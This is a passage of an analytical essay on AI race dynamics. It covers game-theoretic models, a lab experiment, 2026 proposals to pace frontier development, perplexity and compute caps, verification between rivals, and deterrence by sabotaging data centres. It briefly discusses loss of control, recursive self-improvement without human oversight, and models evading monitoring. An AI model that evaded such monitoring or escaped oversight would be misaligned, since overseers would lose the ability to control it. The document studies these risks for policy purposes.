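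The race is a game of Chicken if most of the danger comes from both sides racing at once. For example, if the chance of disaster is 2% with one racer and 20% with two, and *L* = 15, then the payoff is 3.7 for racing alone, −1 for each side when both race, and only −0.3 for holding back while the other races.

A disaster has to be fairly large to have these effects. In the table, a loss of 10 is more than three times what each side gets from joint restraint. An official who thinks losing control of AI would be about as bad as losing to China still faces a prisoner's dilemma, while one who thinks it would be ten times as bad does not.

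### Racing to the Precipice

Much of the formal work on AI races builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

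A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, *μ*, sets how widely capability varies. When *μ* is large, capability decides most races, so skipping precautions gains little.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is lower, so more teams or more enmity reduces safety. The table shows the chance of disaster under their formulas when *μ* = 2.

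| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the danger grows as the teams learn more. A team that knows nothing about its position has an average chance of winning, which it could lose by being careless, but a team that learns it is weak can win only by cutting safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its own safety until the second team no longer finds it worth competing. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster.

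Both patterns have exceptions. If capability matters little and enmity between teams is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. When capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, extra teams can reduce the danger, because a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

### Races between states

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the highest score always wins, so a team in close second has a strong reason to reduce safety a little further. Real research also involves luck. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states and add a "decisiveness" number, *m*, that measures how reliably the higher score wins. A state with a 0.2-point lead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% if *m* is 20.

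More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because states gain less from cutting safety when luck may cancel their advantage. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. In the model's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. Openness reduces the pressure to cut safety when states learn they are far apart, but increases it when they learn they are close. The first effect is larger when luck matters more. The warning about too much information therefore applies mainly late in a race, when everyone knows how to build the technology and only speed is in question.

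Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser's carelessness can also cause the disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both are less careful.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines which rivals are dangerous. In its model, states learn over time and choose when to deploy a technology they don't fully understand. A state that is far behind waits, because cutting corners would not let it win. The dangerous rival is a capable laggard that badly wants the leader to lose. Safety research can also backfire, because making a risky technology somewhat safer makes it more tempting to deploy. Beyond a certain level of safety, however, further improvements reduce the total risk.

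These first two models assume that a disaster is never worse than the victory of a hated rival, which favours racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, two states choose between racing to superintelligence, which carries a 15% risk of losing control, and pausing, which carries no risk. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing control does damage *C* to both states, and *C* can be arbitrarily large. Each state's chance of winning depends on the gap in capability and on how uncertain the technology is.

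When two equally capable states compete in a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for *C*. Whatever the other does, each state races if *C* is below about 1.6 and pauses if it is above about 8.9. Between the thresholds they are in a stag hunt, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling the uncertainty instead lowers them to 0.8 and 2.2, because racing is less attractive when neither state knows how far there is to go.

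If two competitors are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races. This can happen if the leader would win 90% of the time when both pause. The leader is then willing to pause even against a racing rival once *C* is about 1, but the laggard keeps racing against a pausing leader until *C* reaches 3.7.

A threshold of 1.6 is low for a loss of control that might mean extinction, which supports a moratorium, but the model makes pausing look better than it is. It assumes that when both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, safely and without delay, whereas a real moratorium would postpone the benefits for everyone. Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. These are signs of public concern, but much weaker evidence of what a president would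 risk to stay ahead of China.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In all of these models except *Safety Not Guaranteed*, each side chooses once, but companies can speed up, slow down and react to each other for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, published by Fudenberg and Koh in September 2026, models two firms that each set a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment.

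A firm's capability is its total progress so far. The safety threshold is the level of capability that researchers and institutions know how to handle, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. No disaster can happen while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once that firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard may grow as the leader gets further above the threshold. Pacing here means both firms advance at speed *g*, staying exactly at the threshold.

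Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at a rate *α* and lowers its rival's at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms gain when both advance. Their profits grow at a rate of *α* − *β* if both race and *g*(*α* − *β*) if both pace. With *α* − *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, and time measured in years, that is 10% a year against 5%. Joint pacing therefore pays both firms more than joint racing once the effective hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. (The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the real, changing one.)

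That comparison shows which outcome both firms would prefer, but not what each will do when it cannot control the other. Fudenberg and Koh address this with a theorem about Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's strategy depends only on the firms' current positions and the threshold, and neither firm could ever gain by changing only its own strategy. The theorem has two cutoffs, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α*. The upper cutoff depends on *α* itself, not just on *α* − *β*, so the table assumes that *α* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2.

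| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into, starting level on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| From 0.05 to 0.15 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The lower cutoff is also the point at which joint pacing starts to leave firms better off than joint racing. A firm that always races is guaranteed at least the payoff from joint racing, because a slower rival can only improve its position. So if firms do better under joint racing than joint pacing, no promise to pace will last.

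The upper cutoff applies to a leader on the threshold whose rival races no matter what. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its growth and avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. The rival's progress will hurt the leader either way, so *β* doesn't affect the decision. Above 0.15, avoiding the hazard for that period is worth the lost growth, so the leader should slow down for a while even though Premise 1 is true by assumption.

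Between the cutoffs, the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Each would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring that about alone. The width of this range is (1 − *g*)*β*, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to the other. A firm may not lose much by slowing down when its rival doesn't. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries pacing while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout.

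Firms already above the threshold may choose not to pace, because they would have to wait for safety research to catch up and would face the hazard while they waited. With a discount rate of 20% a year and a constant hazard of 0.1 added to the numbers above, two level firms gain from waiting only if safety research can catch up within about two years and four months. If it needs longer, both do better by racing on, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

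Pacing is more likely when safety research is faster, when firms are more patient and, less obviously, when the technology is more dangerous. Firms hold back only because a disaster would cost them their profits, so a small risk gives them little reason to slow down. If the hazard rises steadily with distance from the threshold, firms can still race even when safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm.

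### Hidden progress

AI companies have more capable models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see the new model. A firm that secretly speeds up gains a lead of (1 − *g*) for each unit of time in the lag. When the rival finds out, it can race in response, but it can't remove the lead.

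Below the lower cutoff, joint pacing is impossible even without a lag, and above the upper cutoff it can survive any lag. Between the two, it survives only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest tolerable lag is about eight months at a hazard of 0.06 and about four years at a hazard of 0.1. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger is only just large enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms could gain by letting an outside evaluator track their internal models.

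This need not contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous, because their teams learn who is strong and then make a single choice, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether the other has sped up and can respond. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a firm a reason to hurry, but knowing that the rival would notice gives it a reason to hold back. An evaluator inside a laboratory would probably learn both how strong the laboratory is and whether it has sped up, so it matters which of these the evaluator passes on.

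In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found a different problem with openness. In their model, a firm that stops can never restart, and each firm suspects the other might never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster. If trust is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. Quicker detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would like to stop second and good monitoring means it loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first makes sense again only when detection becomes very fast.

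### How much of the speed comes from competition

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between three companies during the period when AI takes over AI research. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. In the model, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, they would take 69 months, with a 4% chance of catastrophe.

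The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose the assumed speed. The model is more informative about why the companies move so fast. Each wants the prize for finishing first, and each bears only a third of the danger it creates. When Gan removes these causes one at a time and averages over the order, the contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the extra catastrophe risk. If the assumed chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share falls to 44%. Liability rules that made each company pay for all the danger it creates would therefore leave much of the extra risk in place.

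One company that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

### A race in the laboratory

All these results assume that the players calculate correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed 2,888 choices by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company that chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more that round, 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe and 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe.

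A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, or 50 if the two were level. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The rules imply the following average earnings for players who make the same choice in every round.

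| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

The real game is more complicated because players could change their choices between rounds. Still, in the 10% version, racing was the better choice whatever the other player did, while the other two versions look like stag hunts in which two careful players earn far more than two reckless ones. Participants often chose Unsafe in all three versions.

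Domingos and Han had predicted, in a plan registered before the experiment, that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their attitudes to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The difference between 60% and 90% was practically zero (Cohen's *d*, which measures a difference in standard deviations, was −0.03). The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others, with a *d* of 0.34 against the 60% group and 0.32 against the 90% group. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, apparently by mistake.)

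The other player's previous choice mattered more. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival had chosen it. The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. After a round in which both had played Safe, each extra step of lead was associated with about a 25% reduction in the odds of choosing Unsafe, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis excluded the participant's first move. Among participants who had just played Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to play it again. Both effects come from exploratory analyses, and neither analysis establishes causation.

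The experiment therefore supports the idea that people copy a rival's recklessness, and gives weaker support to the idea that losing makes them reckless. It did not test how people act when a disaster would be shared, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. An executive whose mistakes would mostly hurt other people has less reason to be careful than these participants had.

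When *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) put frontier language models into the same game, the models followed more extreme policies and people varied more.

### What the models leave out

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms agree about the hazard and the position of the safety threshold, but real companies do not. With the numbers used earlier, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.02 will want to race and one that puts it at 0.1 will want to pace, even if they trust each other completely. AI researchers disagree at least this much. In surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and the rest saw a smaller chance.

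In the model, a disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms which also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. At a hazard of 0.04, only racing lasts, but that hazard is a 4% chance every year of a disaster that might kill people who own no shares in either firm. The model explains why such firms would race but doesn't address whether racing is justified.

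Countries and companies are not single decision-makers. Roussel and colleagues mention that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a policy that looks good before then. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, impatience of this kind favours racing. A chief executive who needs to raise money this year is in a similar position.

That model fixes the speed of safety research, whereas real laboratories decide how much to spend on it, and better AI may help with the work. Gan does let companies spend more on safety. Requiring every company to devote a quarter of its computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, still far above the 4% under a common limit on speed. But that result depends on Gan's assumption that extra spending brings diminishing returns, and nobody knows how fast they diminish.

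Where racing and pacing are both possible, the payoffs alone do not determine which will happen. The outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do, and each side forms those expectations partly from speeches, leaked plans and budgets.

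## How rivals can agree to slow down, and why it is hard

An agreement is one way to change what each side expects of the other. Premise 4 of the argument from competition is that no available form of restraint would do better than proceeding. People usually defend it by saying that the others will not stop. According to *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from employees of the leading AI companies, every company and country is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow" as AI research becomes automated.

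If competitors would carry on regardless, a company has a reason not to stop alone, but the same fact is no objection to stopping together and may even support rules that bind everyone. A skipper who leaves fish in the sea so that the stock can recover mostly helps the next boat. That is a good reason not to cut the catch alone, and it is also the standard reason for quotas. An executive who says that competitors would carry on, but opposes a rule that would restrain them too, therefore needs a further argument. The rule might not cover the competitors that matter, cheating might be easy, or the technology might not be dangerous. Whether any of these is true depends on the particular agreement.

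### What an agreement needs

Rivals who distrust each other can still keep a bargain if five conditions hold.

- Each side fears a common danger enough to give up some advantage to avoid it.
- Both sides can measure the limit, so they can tell when someone has crossed it.
- Each side can detect a breach before it gives the cheat a lasting lead.
- Cheating has a cost, such as the other side resuming its own programme.
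- The agreement covers everyone who could defeat its purpose by staying out.

Meeting one condition well can make up for meeting another poorly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, the firms can tolerate much slower detection when the danger is greater. But goodwill at the signing cannot make up for having no detection at all, as the Soviet germ weapons programme showed.

### The test ban of 1963

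By the late 1950s, people in many countries were afraid of fallout from nuclear tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed with almost no warning and carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared them during the moratorium.

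Negotiators had hoped to ban all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how to check for underground ones, which were hard to distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets, who regarded inspectors as spies, offered two or three. In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It provides for no inspectors, because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's borders. The Americans had discovered the first Soviet test in 1949 when their aircraft collected its debris over the Pacific, and Fermi and Rabi had relied on detection from a distance when they proposed a pledge not to build the hydrogen bomb.

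The treaty met most of the conditions. The Cuban missile crisis had added to the fear of fallout, and a country that caught another cheating could withdraw at three months' notice. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty only if the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. The treaty's weak point was coverage, because France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

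After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, its three original signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, and radioactive fallout dropped steeply. But the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, nearly all of them underground, and their weapons kept improving. Negotiators had chosen a limit they could verify, and it reduced fallout much more than it slowed the arms race.

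### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared in late July 2026. It had 1,324 signatories, according to the programmer Simon Willison. They included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the founders of several other companies' research programmes. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

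The letter asks only for tools, but one signatory, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In a stag hunt, a hunter who would prefer the stag will still chase a hare if he suspects that the others doubt he will hunt the stag, so declaring their preferences in public can help the hunters cooperate.

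In September, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would take in outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about how dangerous AI behaves. He now argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk. Within a day, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*.

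In the November sequel, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human oversight, and would control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Such a law would bind domestic competitors whether or not they were willing to sign an agreement.

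On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for keeping limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that shared rules were needed to keep careful companies from falling behind, and that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there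 are no limits".

That is too harsh, because a limit that can be changed still applies until it is changed. But the proposal leaves out most of what made the test ban work. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, makes a similar complaint about the whole debate. He thinks nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, so opponents accuse supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters promise benefits that might never arrive.

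The fear, at least, seems to be shared. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But other incentives remain. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. AI stocks fell in the days after the September essay. The Decoder found OpenAI's call for "slowing frontier development when needed" awkward given its goal of building an automated AI researcher.

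### Perplexity as the limit

OpenAI wants to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The model's loss is the average of −ln *p* over a large body of text, where *p* is the probability it gave the token that did come next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time.

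Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most new abilities come from better prediction, and he published OpenAI's scores going back to GPT-3.5. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 but does not know which ones (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He proposes that companies commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone would be finding a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

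A number measured in training is harder to dispute than a company's judgment that its model is safe. But companies divide text into tokens differently, so Davidmanheim objects that their scores can't be compared directly. In an invented example, two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,200. If one company's system divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. The second company seems to have almost reached the limit, although its model is no better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could solve this fairly easily by testing every company on the same data.

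Perplexity leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems and completing tasks, and this omission is much harder to deal with. Companies measure perplexity after pretraining, when the model has only learned to predict text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own loss curve and setting out the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), some of the figures compare OpenAI models on loss and on a general index of capability.

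| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but isn't the most capable. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all the progress of those years. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a cap would limit progress more today.

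Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how quickly models would keep improving if pretraining were capped. Among reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, those built on base models of equal perplexity still improved about 52% as fast as the best models of their kind (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies that could not improve their pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

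Companies might also cheat. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite and it passes any capability cap based on perplexity. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require reading the training code and data. Even an honest company could keep discovering better training methods that the cap kept it from using. If the cap ended or someone stole the methods, progress could jump.

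The 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground, and a perplexity cap would similarly move AI development into reinforcement learning. Underground tests were at least safer for the public, whereas Kaplan worries that reinforcement learning is the more dangerous kind of training. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Larsen and colleagues accept most of the objections but would still like companies to adopt a cap, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They think it would delay things a little and create a standard that people could improve. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the first version as sufficient.

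Another possibility is to limit the computing power companies use to make models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors verify the figures. In their illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and uses most of what this frees up to serve customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an explosion of AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is probably not enough, and that governments should use it to negotiate a more durable agreement.

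### Seeing inside a rival company

All these limits apply to work inside companies, where a firm could train a forbidden model and secretly use it to speed up its own research. Competitors would have no evidence to collect comparable to the radioactive debris from a nuclear test.

Companies could publish more about their AI development. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's figures for how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. But a company that cheats on a limit can also publish false figures, so someone else has to be able to check them.

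Anthropic gave the evaluation group METR a high level of access to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

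The redactions resemble what a workable inspection system might produce. If rivals trust an evaluator, the evaluator can tell them whether a company has kept to the limit without revealing how the company trains its models or how far ahead it is. That trust will be easier to establish between two companies in San Francisco than between the American and Chinese governments.

### Competition law

Companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to restrict what they supply. A pact to release less capable products later looks much like such an agreement, and a good motive may not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition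 would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected a defence based on competition itself being harmful. The European Union has similar rules. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Antitrust law mainly concerns agreements, so a company can generally set a limit for itself, announce it and hope that others follow. Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, would have each laboratory adopt common limits individually. Lawyers would still worry about a company's public promise to slow down if a named competitor does the same, because a court can infer an agreement from such an exchange.

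Governments can remove the obstacle that competition law poses to agreements between rivals. Congress could pass an exemption, and under the Defense Production Act the president can already approve certain voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. A government could also impose the limit itself, so that companies would not need an agreement with each other. Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private pact but a much smaller one to public regulation, which is a reason to ask the government to slow companies down.

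### Checking on China

No American law binds a Chinese company. An agreement covering both countries would require each to be able to check on the other. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be close to useless for this because an inspector would need to test an unreleased model on a computer inside the laboratory.

Computing power is a better candidate for monitoring. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and large data centres are visible to satellites and use enormous amounts of electricity. But nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check whether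 the snapshots matched the training the owner had declared. The two governments would have to agree on the chips, the inspectors and the sample. As training methods improve, a smaller hidden cluster can also do the same work.

American laboratories would have to accept the same inspections. A company that will not let American competitors read METR's evidence is unlikely to welcome inspectors chosen partly by the Chinese government, and China has as much reason to fear spying as the Soviets had. Dodge and Hochberg would add that China will cheat, but verification only needs to catch cheating before it matters. A hidden project that gained China two weeks would be tolerable, while one that gained it a year might not be.

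American companies could also start slowing down without China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic limits would also slow the Chinese companies that copy American models and methods. Suppose the American lead is three months and American companies halve their speed. Chinese companies would catch up in six months if they continued at full speed, or in 15 months if having less American work to copy slowed them by 30%. Lifland and colleagues see domestic regulation as a first step toward an international agreement, and on these numbers negotiators would have only 6 to 15 months to reach one before the American lead was gone.

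### Who gains from a slowdown

Leading companies that ask for limits on their industry attract suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means using regulation to benefit the companies it is supposed to restrain, in this case by burdening newcomers. Chinese state media have similarly charged that a slowdown would protect American dominance.

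Both charges have some merit. A start-up may struggle to pay for auditors and safety tests that a trillion-dollar company can easily afford. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company that reduces its research can sell far more AI to customers, which might make pacing quite profitable for the companies that are already ahead. But a limit on the most capable models restricts the leading companies first. Smaller companies could keep improving their models until they reached the limit, and a rule could exempt any company that does not train such models. Whether a particular law protects incumbents depends on those details, and a company's motives for supporting the law are poor evidence of the law's effects.

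The Chinese complaint has a precedent. In 1963 the Chinese government denounced the test ban as a fraud designed to preserve the nuclear monopoly of the countries that already had the bomb, and it tested its own bomb the following year. Beijing could say much the same about the current plans. Amodei wants to pace AI without giving up the American lead and to maintain export controls while seeking China's cooperation, which from the Chinese side looks like an offer of permanent second place.

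A fixed ceiling on capability would erode the American lead, because American companies would reach it first and Chinese companies could then catch up. That would make the ceiling more acceptable in Beijing and much less acceptable in Washington. The two governments might bargain over chips or a share of the benefits, but any deal has to leave both better off than racing would. If each insists on an agreement that keeps it ahead, they won't reach one, however good the inspections are.

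### What governments have agreed so far

The US government regards AI as a race and does not favour a general slowdown, but it can slow an American company when officials think the danger is great enough. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities.

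In September 2026 the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Reuters reported on 3 December that six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The White House has also taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

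These measures could make a later agreement easier, since auditors might one day check whether a limit is being followed, and a hotline might keep rivals from mistaking an accident for an attack. But no agreement between the companies or between the two governments yet limits how fast anyone may develop the technology.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries might also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, describes a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, no country would seek sole control of superintelligence because it could expect its rivals to sabotage the project.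 They might start by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training, then launch cyberattacks on its power supply, and finally bomb the data centres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that the great powers are already more or less in this position, because AI projects are so vulnerable. To make it more stable, they propose that countries tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals see enough to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman treat the possibility of such attacks as a reason not to race, whereas MAIM is a policy built on that possibility.

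A threat of sabotage does not depend on anyone's promises. Someone who expects China to break any treaty might still expect it to hesitate to build something that American hackers could wreck. But the threat works only if a country can tell when to carry it out. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a laboratory approaches superintelligence gradually, using the same computers and staff as it uses for commercial work. General Groves was not sure that Germany had no bomb until the Allies had occupied much of the country. A government as anxious as Groves might attack a project that posed no threat, while one that waited for proof might act too late.

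Sabotage may also only delay a rival. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. If a saboteur destroys a data centre, the researchers still have their ideas and probably a copy of the model elsewhere. The policy also requires laboratories to remain vulnerable to sabotage by foreign governments, which makes theft easy too, at a time when most advocates of safety want laboratories to become more secure.

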